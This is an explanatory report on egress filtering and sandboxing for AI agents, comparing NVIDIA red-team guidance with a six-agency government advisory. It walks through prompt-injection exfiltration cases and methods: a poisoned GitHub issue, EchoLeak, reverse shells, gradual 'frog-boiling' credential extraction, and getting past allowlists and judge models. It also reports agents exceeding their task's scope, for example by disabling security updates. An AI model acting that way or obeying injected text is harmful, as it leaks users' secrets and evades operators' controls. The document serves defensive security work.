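# Outbound network control for AI agents: what security guidance requires and where it agrees

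## What outbound network control is and which threats it addresses

Outbound network control is the practice of deciding in advance which outside computers a program may contact, and refusing all other connections. Network engineers call traffic that leaves an environment outbound traffic, or egress, and the practice egress filtering. It is much older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covered it in 2009 in its *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*. *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (Radack, 2009) summarises NIST's advice that an organisation should generally block all inbound and outbound traffic that its firewall policy does not expressly permit.

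An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that acts over several steps without a person approving each one. A coding agent typically works on a machine that holds source code and access keys. It reads text that strangers wrote, and it can open network connections. Its behaviour also varies from run to run, so nobody can list beforehand everything it will try to contact. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues argue from this that the network is the natural place for security controls (*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, 2026). A network rule holds even when an attacker has compromised the agent's reasoning, whereas a rule in the agent's prompt relies on the model it is supposed to restrain. However, only some agents had even basic network filtering in May 2026, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

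### The basic terms

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine places on what a program can read, write and connect to. Enforcement at that level matters because agents write and run new programs as they work. Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code explains that the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to each shell command and every process it starts, so a script the agent has just written runs under the same limits. Anthropic also holds that a sandbox must limit both file and network access, because a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys if the network were open, or tamper with the system to regain network access if the files were unprotected.

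A proxy is a program that all outbound traffic must pass through and that allows or refuses each connection. It works as a control only if the sandbox blocks every other route out, and it has to run outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change its rules.

Those rules are usually lists. An allowlist contains the only destinations an agent may reach, and a denylist contains destinations it may never reach. A denylist alone is weak against an attacker, who can register a new domain that isn't on the list.

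If a destination is on neither list, a default-deny proxy refuses the connection, while a default-ask proxy holds it until a person approves it. Both approaches can work with the same lists. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, recommends default-ask together with a company-wide denylist that individual users cannot override, in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*.

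### What a filter can see

The more of a connection a filter can read, the more specific its rules can be. When an agent opens an encrypted web page, its program first asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's numerical (IP) address. It connects to that address on a numbered port and states the site's hostname while setting up the encryption. It then sends the request inside the encrypted channel.

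The simplest firewall is a packet filter. According to NIST, it checks the source and destination addresses, the protocol, the direction of traffic, and possibly the ports, but ignores content. Filtering by address works poorly for web services because many servers host several sites on one address, and services change their addresses over time. Because addresses change, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on the Kubernetes platform, treats IP rules as insufficient and requires rules written in hostnames.

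A DNS filter can block lookups of any name that is not on the list. But a program that already has an IP address does not need a lookup, and encrypted DNS hides lookups from anyone inspecting the network. A lookup can also send data out, because the name can contain data and the query may reach whoever runs the domain. NVIDIA therefore recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted DNS resolvers.

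Anthropic and OpenAI let users write allowlists of hostnames. A filter that only watches traffic can read the hostname from a field that TLS, the web's standard encryption, has traditionally left in plain text. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies a way to encrypt that field too, and the RFC Editor announced the standard in March 2026 (*RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello*). A passive filter can't read the hostname where sites adopt this, but a compulsory proxy still receives it because the program has to tell the proxy where to connect. However, the program may give the proxy a misleading name. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox could potentially exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowlist, because its proxy does not decrypt traffic by default.

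A proxy can read the content of encrypted traffic only with TLS inspection, in which it decrypts the traffic, checks it and encrypts it again before sending it on. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a proxy cannot read the HTTP method, a word such as GET or POST that states what a request is for, without decryption. It may therefore be unable to tell fetching a page from uploading a file. The drawbacks of inspection are that programs in the sandbox must trust a certificate that the proxy issues, and that the proxy handles every password that passes through it in readable form.

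Full visibility does not settle whether a transfer is appropriate. Tran and colleagues give the example of medical information that belongs in a health application but violates privacy when it reaches a restaurant-booking service. They write that control over connections can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination, but not from oversharing with an approved one. They propose a reference design that labels data and checks each transfer against its purpose, but they leave open how narrow such permissions should be.

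### Three threats

Exfiltration means moving data out of an environment to someone not entitled to it. Attackers usually get agents to do this through indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a code repository, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no access to the machine, because the agent already has the data and the means to send it. NVIDIA names source code and the keys to other systems as the main targets.

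An attacker may instead use the same kind of injected text to take remote control of the machine. The text leads the agent to run a program that connects to the attacker's server and carries out the commands it receives, which is known as a reverse shell. A firewall that screens only incoming traffic does not stop this, because the connection starts from the inside. The attacker can then explore the machine, test its defences and try to break out of the sandbox. NVIDIA describes remote access as the most obvious and direct threat of network access and lists exfiltration after it. If an outbound filter blocks the first connection, the malicious program keeps running, but the attacker cannot send it commands.

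Even without an attacker, an agent pursuing a legitimate task may submit a form, change a record or probe a website that its user never meant it to touch. Tran and colleagues note that agents can exceed the scope of a request even when they operate as intended. In 2026, AI laboratories had to deal with agents reaching real websites. The programmer Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, distinguishes accidental damage from prompt injection, which worries him more.

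The same allowlist protects against these three threats to different degrees. It is strong against remote control, where the attacker needs a live connection to their own server, and fairly strong against exfiltration. It helps against an agent's own mistakes only while the affected site is off the list. If the task requires that site, the allowlist permits the connection whatever the agent does there, so another control has to limit the agent's actions, such as credentials that allow reading but not writing.

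### A worked example: the poisoned GitHub issue

The *Agent internet access* page of OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, gives the following small example of exfiltration.

1. A user asks Codex to fix an issue, meaning a bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub.
2. Codex retrieves the issue. The text reports that a script causes an error, quotes the script, and asks the reader to run it and provide the output.
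3. The model treats this as part of the task and runs the script.
4. The script takes the latest commit, the most recent saved change to the code, and posts it to httpbin.org, a public service for testing web requests that stands in for the attacker's server.

Little in the issue looks like an attack, and a developer trying to reproduce the bug might well run the same line. OpenAI says the example leaks the last commit message, but this may understate the loss, because the Git command normally prints the changed lines of code too.

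Default-deny can stop the attack earliest. Codex's cloud agent has no internet access unless the user enables it, so by default the agent can't retrieve the issue from GitHub. If the user pastes the issue's text into the request instead, the attack gets further. The model follows the instruction and the script reads the commit, but the script can't connect to httpbin.org to send it.

With an allowlist, the issue still arrives and the model still runs the script, but the filter refuses the upload at step 4. The agent needs github.com for this task, and OpenAI's preset list of common software sources includes github.com but not httpbin.org. However, the attacker chooses the destination and could choose one on the list. The list has 71 domains, and Willison (2025) remarked in *Codex agent internet access*, on the day OpenAI introduced the feature, that any of them might turn out to offer a way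 to take data out. Github.com itself accepts uploads from anyone with an account. OpenAI also offers a setting that restricts the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are methods meant for retrieving information. This would block the script, which uses POST, at any destination, but data could still leak through the web address in a GET request.

Human approval also comes at step 4 if the system asks about connections, or at step 3 if it asks about commands. Under default-ask, the upload waits while a person sees that the agent wants to contact httpbin.org. The attack ends if that person refuses, but it is doubtful that people do. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, and that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had some interest in a low refusal rate, because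 it was arguing for an automatic reviewer that it says would have blocked 89% of those actions. The study also tested commands, not network connections. Even so, the result suggests that approval is a weak main defence. NVIDIA's red team gives the likely reason, which is that people who must approve many actions get used to approving them.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the general pattern behind the Codex example. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. For Codex, these were the repository, the issue, and the connection to httpbin.org.

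The problem arises because language models follow instructions in whatever text they receive. The user's request, a web page and the output of a tool all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably judge an instruction's authority by where it came from. Vendors sell filters to detect injected instructions and often claim that they catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in security. Attackers can usually make twenty attempts, and if those attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past a filter that catches 95% of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

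Since the theft needs all three elements, removing any one of them prevents it. Private data is often the reason for having the agent, and an agent that reads email or bug reports cannot avoid untrusted text. Willison considers the outbound channel by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the many cases he had collected by June 2025, usually by closing that channel. This fix does not depend on the model's judgement, because the connection fails even if an attacker tricks the model into opening every file on the machine and preparing a message to send out.

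Outbound network control limits where an agent can send data, but injected text can still fool the model. OpenAI built Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026, on this reasoning. Although the setting limits outbound requests, OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still reach the model and affect its behaviour or accuracy. An agent with no outbound network access can still delete files, give its user a false answer, or write a security flaw into code that the user later publishes.

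Newer models weaken the premise that an attacker will eventually succeed, but they don't make the outbound limit redundant. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts based on 72 scenarios against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with Anthropic's automatic reviewer switched on. None succeeded, a large improvement on the record Willison described a year earlier. However, zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and attempts that share 72 scenarios are not fully independent. A fixed set of scenarios also cannot represent an attacker who adapts to the defence. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any such reviewer could catch a malicious software package disguised as a routine step in running software tests.

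In practice, the outbound channel is hard to close completely. Data can leave through an image loaded from a web address or a link the user clicks. Allowlists have also included destinations that attackers can use. Google's coding tool Antigravity restricted its browser to listed domains in November 2025, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could leak files through Anthropic's own API, a permitted destination, into an attacker's account there. A hostname rule cannot prevent this because the legitimate user and the attacker use the same hostname, and only the account credentials inside the encrypted request differ.

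### EchoLeak: a documented case

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security reported a vulnerability they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's email and documents. An email from an outsider could lead Copilot to disclose internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 that required no action from customers, and the vulnerability became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also records.

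Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker's prompt injection causing concrete data exfiltration from a production AI system. That claim is too strong if it means any data exfiltration, since Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, classed it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products and another instance of the lethal trifecta. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click from the user. Copilot had a classifier for injected instructions, but the researchers' email got past it.

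Microsoft scored the vulnerability in this case 9.3 (critical) on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both scores appear in the record reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Both organizations judged that an attacker could exploit the vulnerability over the network, with low complexity and without an account or any action by the user, and seriously compromise confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of data integrity.

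The current record puts EchoLeak in the weakness class CWE-74, injection, which covers software that fails to neutralise special elements before passing text to another component. An earlier entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the narrower class CWE-77, command injection. Neither class fits well, because a programmer can neutralise the characters that turn data into a command in a database query, but ordinary language cannot be cleaned as strictly, as Reddy and Gujral observe.

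Microsoft could repair EchoLeak centrally because Copilot is a hosted service. Hosting also affects who can filter the traffic, because a customer's firewall cannot block a connection that never crosses the customer's network. In Shadowleak, a related case from the same summer, the outbound request came from OpenAI's servers, where ChatGPT's Deep Research agent was running, so it might never have appeared in the customer's network monitoring. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August 2025.

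## The NVIDIA AI Red Team's mandatory controls

In two 2026 posts, NVIDIA's AI Red Team called for outbound network limits on agents. The team's index page dates the posts to 30 January and 30 July. The January post covers coding agents running on a developer's own machine. The July post, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, is based on six months of attacking agents, most of which people reach through a chat service. NVIDIA recommended default-ask in January and default-deny in July, without explaining the change.

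### Three controls that depend on one another

In January NVIDIA called three controls mandatory:

1. Block network access to arbitrary sites.
2. Block file writes outside the workspace, the project folder in which the agent works.
3. Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

The two file controls also protect the network control. Git and curl read their settings from files in the user's home folder, and changing an address there can redirect data to an attacker. An agent's own configuration can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically on certain events, often outside the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks an attacker's connection, the attacker could have the agent write a hook that makes the same connection from outside. NVIDIA does not allow an approval prompt to override the ban on configuration changes. Only a user may make these changes, by editing the file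 by hand.

NVIDIA calls these controls mandatory but introduces them as either required or highly recommended, and asks readers to adapt them to their use case and their organisation's risk tolerance. It sets no minimum that every organisation should meet. The team claims that the three controls together block the simple attacks it has seen in practice, but it lists several remaining dangers, including flaws in the operating system's kernel and secrets that the agent can read.

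Under the January rules for outbound traffic, the company denylist takes precedence over tightly scoped allowlists, and users cannot override it. A proxy or rules on IP addresses and ports can enforce the allowlists. A person must approve any other connection. For example, the sandbox would block a file-sharing site on the denylist and allow a package registry on the allowlist, both without asking the developer, but it would ask before connecting to a documentation site on neither list. DNS lookups may go only to trusted resolvers.

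The team names no domains for either list because it thinks use cases vary too much. Readers must therefore make the hardest decisions themselves, such as whether to allowlist GitHub. The post is also slightly inconsistent. In a passage on sandboxing the whole development environment, NVIDIA would permit outbound traffic only for calls to properly configured remote tool servers. Read literally, this would rule out the package registry.

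### Why the operating system should enforce the limits

An agent's application can inspect a command before it starts, but if that command launches another program, the application cannot see or control what the new program does. NVIDIA says attackers often exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a restricted one. An operating-system control, such as Seatbelt on macOS, can also restrict the launched program. NVIDIA expects such controls to make lists of permitted commands redundant, but would keep the lists as a backup.

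Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded an example in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, which tested the security settings of six coding agents. One agent, Qwen Code, read poisoned project notes containing an instruction to run an unauthorised checking program. Its command allowlist rejected the program, but the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the list, and the attack succeeded in full. Across all six agents, command allowlists reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% to 50.0%.

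A proxy has a similar weakness if nothing forces programs to use it. Many programs find the proxy's address in an environment variable, a setting that each process inherits and can delete. *Arctic-SWE*, a report on training coding agents, notes that the model can see and unset these variables (*Arctic-SWE* (2026)). Its developers therefore block direct traffic at the network layer. At startup, each sandbox also tries to reach three addresses that should be blocked, and the run stops if any of them answers. NVIDIA advises organisations to validate their sandboxes regularly, and a startup check like this is an easy way to do so.

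Most sandboxes share the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let an attacker escape. NVIDIA therefore recommends a full virtual machine, but doesn't list it as a mandatory control.

### Stored approvals and tired reviewers

NVIDIA says that every exception should need a fresh approval and that approvals should never be stored, because a single legitimate approval gives later attacks a way in. For example, a developer might let an agent upload a harmless report to a file-sharing site. The developer reviewed only that transfer, but a stored approval would cover every later transfer to the same site. Injected text could then make the agent send source code there without another approval request.

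Stored rules also tend to be broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much.

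Fresh approvals mean more prompts, and people get worse at judging prompts as they see more of them. In the Anthropic experiment described above, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is weak evidence on its own because most prompts are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they push back when they have something they can assess.

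Many approval prompts give users very little to assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The study also found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the other evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with practitioners, likewise suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

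NVIDIA's two demands therefore conflict. Fresh approval is useful only if prompts are rare, which requires an allowlist that covers nearly all routine work. NVIDIA accepts this and describes manual approval as an infrequently used fallback. A good sandbox also reduces prompts, because the agent can act freely inside it. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, a figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). With a poor allowlist, a developer who faces dozens of network prompts a day will probably approve them without checking, and the ban on stored approvals then adds annoyance but little safety.

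NVIDIA's own NemoClaw, which runs agents in the company's OpenShell sandbox, doesn't follow the red team's rule. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, a destination stays open after an operator approves it until someone destroys the sandbox. This is safer than a permanent rule, but for an agent that runs for weeks, it is much the same as the "allow once, run many" arrangement that the red team calls inadequate.

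### Six months of assessments

In July NVIDIA reported four failures that typically recurred in the agents its testers could exploit, whatever software the agents were built on:

- People without authorisation could use the agent.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outbound connections.
- It could read secrets in plain text.

Missing access control was the most common failure. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. The failures are worse in combination because a tester could message someone else's agent, ask it to write and run a Python script, use the script to open a reverse shell, and then read access tokens directly. NVIDIA says one agent wrote and ran the reverse shell itself after testers gave it a plausible context.

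To address the third failure, the team calls for a default-deny policy with an allowlist of only the endpoints the agent's expected tasks require. It wants this policy enforced at every network boundary the agent touches, through controls the agent cannot change. Covering every boundary matters because the agent's tools may run on other machines, and a strict rule on the agent's container does not restrict requests that a tool server elsewhere makes on the agent's behalf.

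Where such limits were in place, the testers lost their direct connection and had to do everything by talking to the agent. They had to keep the conversation on course, get past filters on the agent's output, and start again when the agent began to refuse. NVIDIA says this slowed them down and made successful attacks less reliable, but doesn't say it stopped them.

This testimony is useful because it comes from skilled attackers describing what got in their way. It is hard to turn into an estimate because NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested, how many had outbound limits or how much longer the attacks took. NVIDIA also recommends OpenShell, among other sandboxes, so it has some interest in the conclusion.

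### Secrets that leave through the chat window

Even without a reverse shell, the testers could often extract credentials through the chat, using a method NVIDIA calls "frog-boiling". They asked for a series of ordinary-looking tasks designed to fail. They then pretended to discover with the agent that a credential was causing the errors, and persuaded the agent to display it. An outbound filter does not prevent this, because the agent needs the chat channel to answer its users.

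NVIDIA advises keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. A dedicated secrets manager should store them, and only the process that needs a secret should receive it, in memory and on demand. If a task requires a credential, the organisation should issue a short-lived token with narrow permissions and revoke it when the task ends. A proxy outside the sandbox can also add the credential to a request, so the agent never holds it.

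In July, NVIDIA said that agents should never have access to persistent secrets. This is stricter than its January advice, which recommended but did not require giving the sandbox only the secrets that a task needs, ideally through a mechanism the agent couldn't access directly. The July guidance specifically warns against environment variables, a standard place for secrets in ordinary software, because an agent that can run commands can print them all with a single command.

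Leakage through chat is a bigger problem for a shared agent than for a coding agent on a developer's laptop, where the person in the chat usually owns the secrets. This probably explains why NVIDIA put access control first in its July recommendations and default-deny third. Withholding secrets prevents an agent from revealing them, but the agent can still misuse any credential it can use through an intermediary.

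### Why the controls belong outside the model

The defence NVIDIA encountered most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge inputs or outputs. The testers regularly got past these defences by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. They also asked agents to install a software package that ran malicious code during installation. A judge model tends to allow such a command because developers routinely install packages. NVIDIA therefore wants packages installed only from validated repositories, never from arbitrary web addresses.

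Controlled experiments support the argument, at least for older models. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested web content containing instructions to leak a secret. GPT-4o refused every openly worded version, but when the instructions presented the leak as something routine, such as a mandatory integrity signature, the strongest wordings succeeded every time. In *Silent Egress*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), telling a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, never to follow instructions from web content only reduced leaks from 100% of runs to 66.7%. Marking web content as untrusted with special tags made no difference when used alone.

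NVIDIA concludes that prompt-based guardrails and judge models "do not close any of these gaps", but judge models can still reduce the number of successful attacks. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 95.6% of the time against agents that skipped approval and 29.2% of the time against agents whose permission requests went to a separate reviewing model. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked Anthropic's automatic reviewer with synthetic examples. Anthropic reports that the reviewer missed 7% of them after improvements, down from 12%.

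These are large reductions, but an attacker may be able to reword a request until a judge accepts it, which doesn't work against a network rule. NVIDIA recommends recent models for judging as the last of eight measures, and says that people with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them.

### A change of mind or a different kind of agent?

The change from default-ask to default-deny is smaller than it sounds. The January post recommends default-ask for network connections, but its general scheme for sandbox rules applies default-deny to anything unlisted, with case-by-case approval. NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, another page of the NemoClaw documentation, likewise describes the product as deny-by-default, although the product asks an operator about each unlisted destination. NVIDIA thus sometimes uses "default-deny" for a system in which a person can still approve exceptions.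 The July recommendations on outbound traffic, however, no longer mention such approval.

The different kind of agent explains most of this. A developer working with a coding agent knows the task and can often tell whether a connection makes sense. An always-on assistant may run with nobody watching, and if it asks the person in the chat for permission, that person may be the attacker. The July post refers readers to NVIDIA's design for always-on agents, *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, which takes a similar approach. It blocks all internet traffic except to services approved in advance, and keeps human approval for actions that change a system, such as merging code.

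Still, six months of successful attacks may also have made the team stricter. NVIDIA says the patterns in the July post generalise to any agent, which would include coding agents. But it doesn't withdraw the January advice, and the two posts are compatible if default-ask applies when a trusted person is present and default-deny applies when nobody is.

### Measured effects of outbound limits

There is little research on this question. The 2026 review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only one paper under network egress control, and that paper is about messages between agents. However, at least three studies from 2026 measured attacks with and without a limit on outbound network traffic.

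Zhu and colleagues ran six coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2, on two tasks that required network access, repeating each task ten times per setting. Malicious project files caused an installation or a test report to send data to an attacker's server. Singh and Srinivasa (*Where Agent Defenses Fail*, 2026) gave one locally run model 18 tasks with injected instructions and 12 ordinary tasks, each twice per setting. Lan and colleagues used a web page that contained instructions for the agent to send out an API key, with 30 runs per defence.

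| Study | Limit | Successful attacks, without and with the limit | Legitimate work completed, without and with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Network isolation | 57.1% and 0.8% of 240 checks | 90.9% and 66.4% of 660 checks |
| Singh and Srinivasa | No network, plus protected files | 12 and 0 of 36 runs | 24 and 12 of 24 runs |
| Lan and colleagues | Domain allowlist | 30 and 0 of 30 runs | Not reported |

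Attacks fell sharply in all three, but the Lan result was almost certain in advance. The model attempted the upload in all 30 runs with the allowlist, and the filter blocked every attempt because the attacker's domain was not on the list. This confirms that the filter doesn't depend on the model, but it doesn't show whether the filter would stop an attacker who uses a permitted site.

In the Zhu experiment, 161 of the 162 additional failed checks were for required network interactions, while results for checks on the code itself barely changed. In one task, Claude Code could not fetch packages from the registry, which also prevented the malicious installation step from running. An allowlist containing only the registry, which is closer to what NVIDIA recommends, might have let the installation proceed and blocked the upload. The study didn't test such an allowlist separately, so its 24.5-point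 loss is probably a poor guide to the loss a well-made allowlist would cause.

Singh and Srinivasa come closer to testing one. Six of their 12 successful attacks without controls changed protected files, so the network limit could have stopped only the other six, which disclosed a secret. They then let a program outside the sandbox deliver the agent's requests to an approved service. All 24 ordinary runs succeeded again, but four attacks now leaked the secret. This is the oversharing with an approved destination that Tran and colleagues describe.

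They also tried checking what the requests contained. Blocking any request that included a complete line from the secrets file left two leaks, because the agent had sent the secret's value without the label in front of it. A rule that permitted only one fixed public message, in several formats, stopped both attacks in a four-run test and let both legitimate uploads through, but few real tasks need to send only one known message. Outside tests of OpenShell also had mixed results. Strict policies stopped the attacks that Singh and Srinivasa tried, but researchers at the security firm Lasso got data out through approved services, as Underhill (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*.

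All three studies used attacks prepared in advance, while NVIDIA's testers could change their approach when something failed. The testers' account of credentials leaking through chat suggests that the risk from a determined person may be higher than 0.8% or zero.

A fourth study measured only the drawbacks of restrictions. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy combined an outbound allowlist with read-only system files and minimal privileges. The success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible.

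The allowlist may account for little of this loss. Success also fell under a milder policy that only removed administrator rights and left the network open. With GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, success fell from 71.9% to 56.6% under the milder policy and to 53.9% under the strictest. With Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, it fell from 82.0% to 73.0% under the milder policy and to 74.9% under the strictest. In both cases, most of the loss occurred even without an outbound limit. The strictest policy changed several things at once, so these figures cannot isolate the allowlist's effect.

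## The joint guidance of six national cyber security agencies

NVIDIA's red team counts outbound network limits among its mandatory controls. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six government agencies published three months after NVIDIA's January post, gives them much less prominence. The agencies are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres (NCSCs) of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

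ASD (2026) released the guidance on 1 May 2026 for governments, large organisations and operators of infrastructure. The guidance gives separate advice to developers, vendors and operators of agents. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, because agents are IT systems and face many of the same threats as other systems.

### Five categories of risk

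The agencies sort the dangers into five categories:

- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent and inherits the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts.
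- **Behaviour risks** cover agents that act in ways nobody intended, with or without an attacker. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structural risks** arise from the links between agents, tools and outside services, through which one error or malicious instruction can spread.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted or which component was at fault.

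Exfiltration appears under several of these headings. The agencies warn that an attacker could use a compromised agent like a malicious insider, and that an agent could use its tools to send data out unnoticed. But none of their five worked scenarios shows data being sent to an outside server. Excessive permissions contribute to three of them, which involve altered contracts, manipulated refunds and deleted firewall logs. The other two involve cascading failures among poorly coordinated agents, and an error that can't be traced because the records are too fragmented to explain a decision.

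### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives, such as eliminating a low-value process instead of automating it. This advice is strict for critical infrastructure and defence, where the agencies say agents already support mission-critical work.

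The restriction looks more like a starting point than a permanent limit, because the rest of the document is less strict. Its conclusion recommends beginning with low-risk tasks, and its deployment advice lets operators increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases. It also contains rules for high-stakes actions, which would be largely unnecessary if agents never took such actions.

An agent can pose a high risk even when its task is low-risk. Fixing a reported bug is routine work, but in the Codex example above, the agent could read private code and send it to a stranger. An organisation therefore has to assess what the agent can read and where it can connect, as well as the task itself.

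### What the agencies ask of outbound traffic

The agencies mention "network egress" once, in their advice on human oversight. They recommend human review or approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Several other recommendations affect outbound traffic, but none is specifically about it.

| Recommendation | Intended readers | Effect on outbound connections |
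|---|---|---|
| Human approval where errors are costly | Vendors and operators | A person decides before the connection goes ahead |
| Isolation and segmentation | Vendors and operators | Contains a failing agent, but sets no rule for internet destinations |
| Deny lists, as one kind of hard constraint | Vendors and operators | Could block known bad destinations, but the agencies don't say what to list |
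| Data loss prevention tuned to agents | Developers and vendors | Could detect or block sensitive data on its way out |
| Controls wherever information enters or exits | Developers | Covers tool calls, but leaves the type of control open |
| Allow list of approved tools | Developers and vendors | Limits which tools an agent uses, but not where they connect |

These recommendations do not include a default-deny list of permitted destinations. The list of approved tools is no substitute, because a single approved tool, such as a browser, may be able to reach any website.

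Data loss prevention, which checks outgoing content for sensitive material, comes closest to addressing exfiltration directly. But a network filter can do this only if it can read the content, and the agencies don't discuss TLS inspection. Matching known secrets is also unreliable, as Singh and Srinivasa found when their agent leaked a secret by leaving off its label.

The agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list may give an agent access beyond its intended privileges. For network destinations, this is true only of an outdated list, which may still permit a site that the agent no longer needs. Under default-deny, a missing entry blocks a connection.

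### Does the guidance imply default-deny?

The agencies arguably did not need to spell out a default-deny rule because they endorse least privilege and zero trust. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its work requires. The guidance's appendix applies this to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". Under a strict reading, an agent that needs one package registry and one code-hosting site could connect only to those two, which is a default-deny allowlist.

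That step is easy for a network engineer, but an organisation could miss it because a program on an ordinary computer usually needs no special permission to open an outbound connection. A team could remove all of an agent's excess permissions to accounts, files and databases and still leave the agent able to contact any server on the internet.

Zero trust supports the argument less well. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the NIST text that the agencies cite forbids trusting anyone merely because of their network location or who owns their device. A system must instead authenticate and authorise each party before giving it access to the organisation's resources. These checks control who can use the organisation's own systems, but an attacker's server will accept stolen data without checking the agent's authority.

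The agencies also recommend a central policy decision point that verifies authorisation for each request. They present it as a way to manage identity and privileges, and don't tell operators to route internet traffic through it. If every outbound connection had to pass through it, as with a compulsory proxy, it could enforce default-deny.

The wording elsewhere suggests that the agencies left readers to decide whether to block unlisted destinations by default. They explicitly tell developers to refuse any agent or cryptographic key missing from a trusted registry, and they restrict tools to an approved list. For destinations, they ask for human approval instead of setting the same rule.

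The 31 further resources listed at the end of the guidance don't make default-deny a requirement either. The list omits NIST's firewall guidelines, which recommend blocking outbound traffic unless a policy permits it. Works on the list may well contain a similar rule, but the agencies offer them as additional and related material and don't direct readers to any of them for rules on an agent's connections. So an operator could follow every explicit recommendation without adopting default-deny, although it is a sound way to apply the guidance.

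### Approving connections one at a time

Taken literally, the advice on network egress would require a person to approve every outbound connection. An agent whose model runs on a vendor's servers makes such a connection each time it calls the model. Installing one software package can add dozens more, because the installer also fetches that package's dependencies. If an agent makes 200 connections in an hour of work and a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each, the reviewer would spend 50 minutes on approvals.

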